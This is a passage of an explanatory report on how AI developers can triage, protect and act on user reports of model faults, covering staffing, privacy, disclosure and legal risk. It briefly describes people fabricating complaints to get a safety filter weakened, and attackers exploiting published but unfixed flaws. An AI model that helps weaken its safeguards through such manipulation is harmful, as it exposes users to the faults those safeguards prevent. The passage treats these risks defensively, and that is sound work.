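Investigating users' reports properly costs money. By Wearne's figures, testing and payments to farmers cost about £655,000 a year in the last years of the Cumbrian and Welsh controls, or nearly £2,000 for each restricted farm. No developer could spend that much on each user, but a developer doesn't need to treat every report separately. If 20,000 reports arrived each week and each took five minutes to read, reading them all would take about 42 full-time staff. If software sorted them into 50 groups and staff read 20 from each, two people could do it. They might miss a rare fault that the software had put in the wrong group, so they should use some of their time to read reports chosen at random.

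Many reports will be too vague to act on. A longer form can draw out more detail but puts people off. The systems that Longpre and colleagues compared had between 7 and 53 questions. Asking only the questions that fit the case is a reasonable compromise. A developer can improve reports further by filling in the model version and settings automatically, with the user's permission, since most people don't know them.

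A useful report often contains private material, such as a contract or a medical question. Privacy controls on such material slowed Anthropic's engineers down in 2025. The developer can ask the user to attach a single conversation and show them exactly what it will receive. FLARE-AI also lets people write a report that the service doesn't store. Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, which are harder to investigate because engineers can't ask the reporter what happened next. A reply address that doesn't reveal the reporter's name would solve most of this problem.

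People may also try to manipulate a developer, for instance by inventing complaints about a safety filter to get it weakened. The best protection is for reports to trigger a test and never to change the model directly. OpenAI had problems in April 2025 partly because it trained directly on users' ratings. Publishing reports creates a different risk, because attackers can exploit flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Coordinated disclosure addresses this by delaying publication, but the delay needs a limit, or a developer could use it to hide an embarrassing fault.

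Both the people who report flaws and those who receive the reports may face legal risk. Testing a model for flaws may break its terms of use, and in a few cases even holding the evidence may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues therefore direct people who find child sexual abuse material to the proper authorities and don't accept it through their form. For other testing, they and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* favour a safe harbour, a promise that researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules won't face legal action.

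Developers may fear that a file of complaints will show a court what they knew and when. SB 53 reduces this fear a little by exempting incident reports from the state's public records law. The exemption doesn't stop a court from demanding the reports, and it shouldn't, since people who have been harmed may need the evidence. Choosing not to collect complaints doesn't protect a developer from lawsuits either, because users will still post them in public and a lawyer can ask why the company didn't read them.
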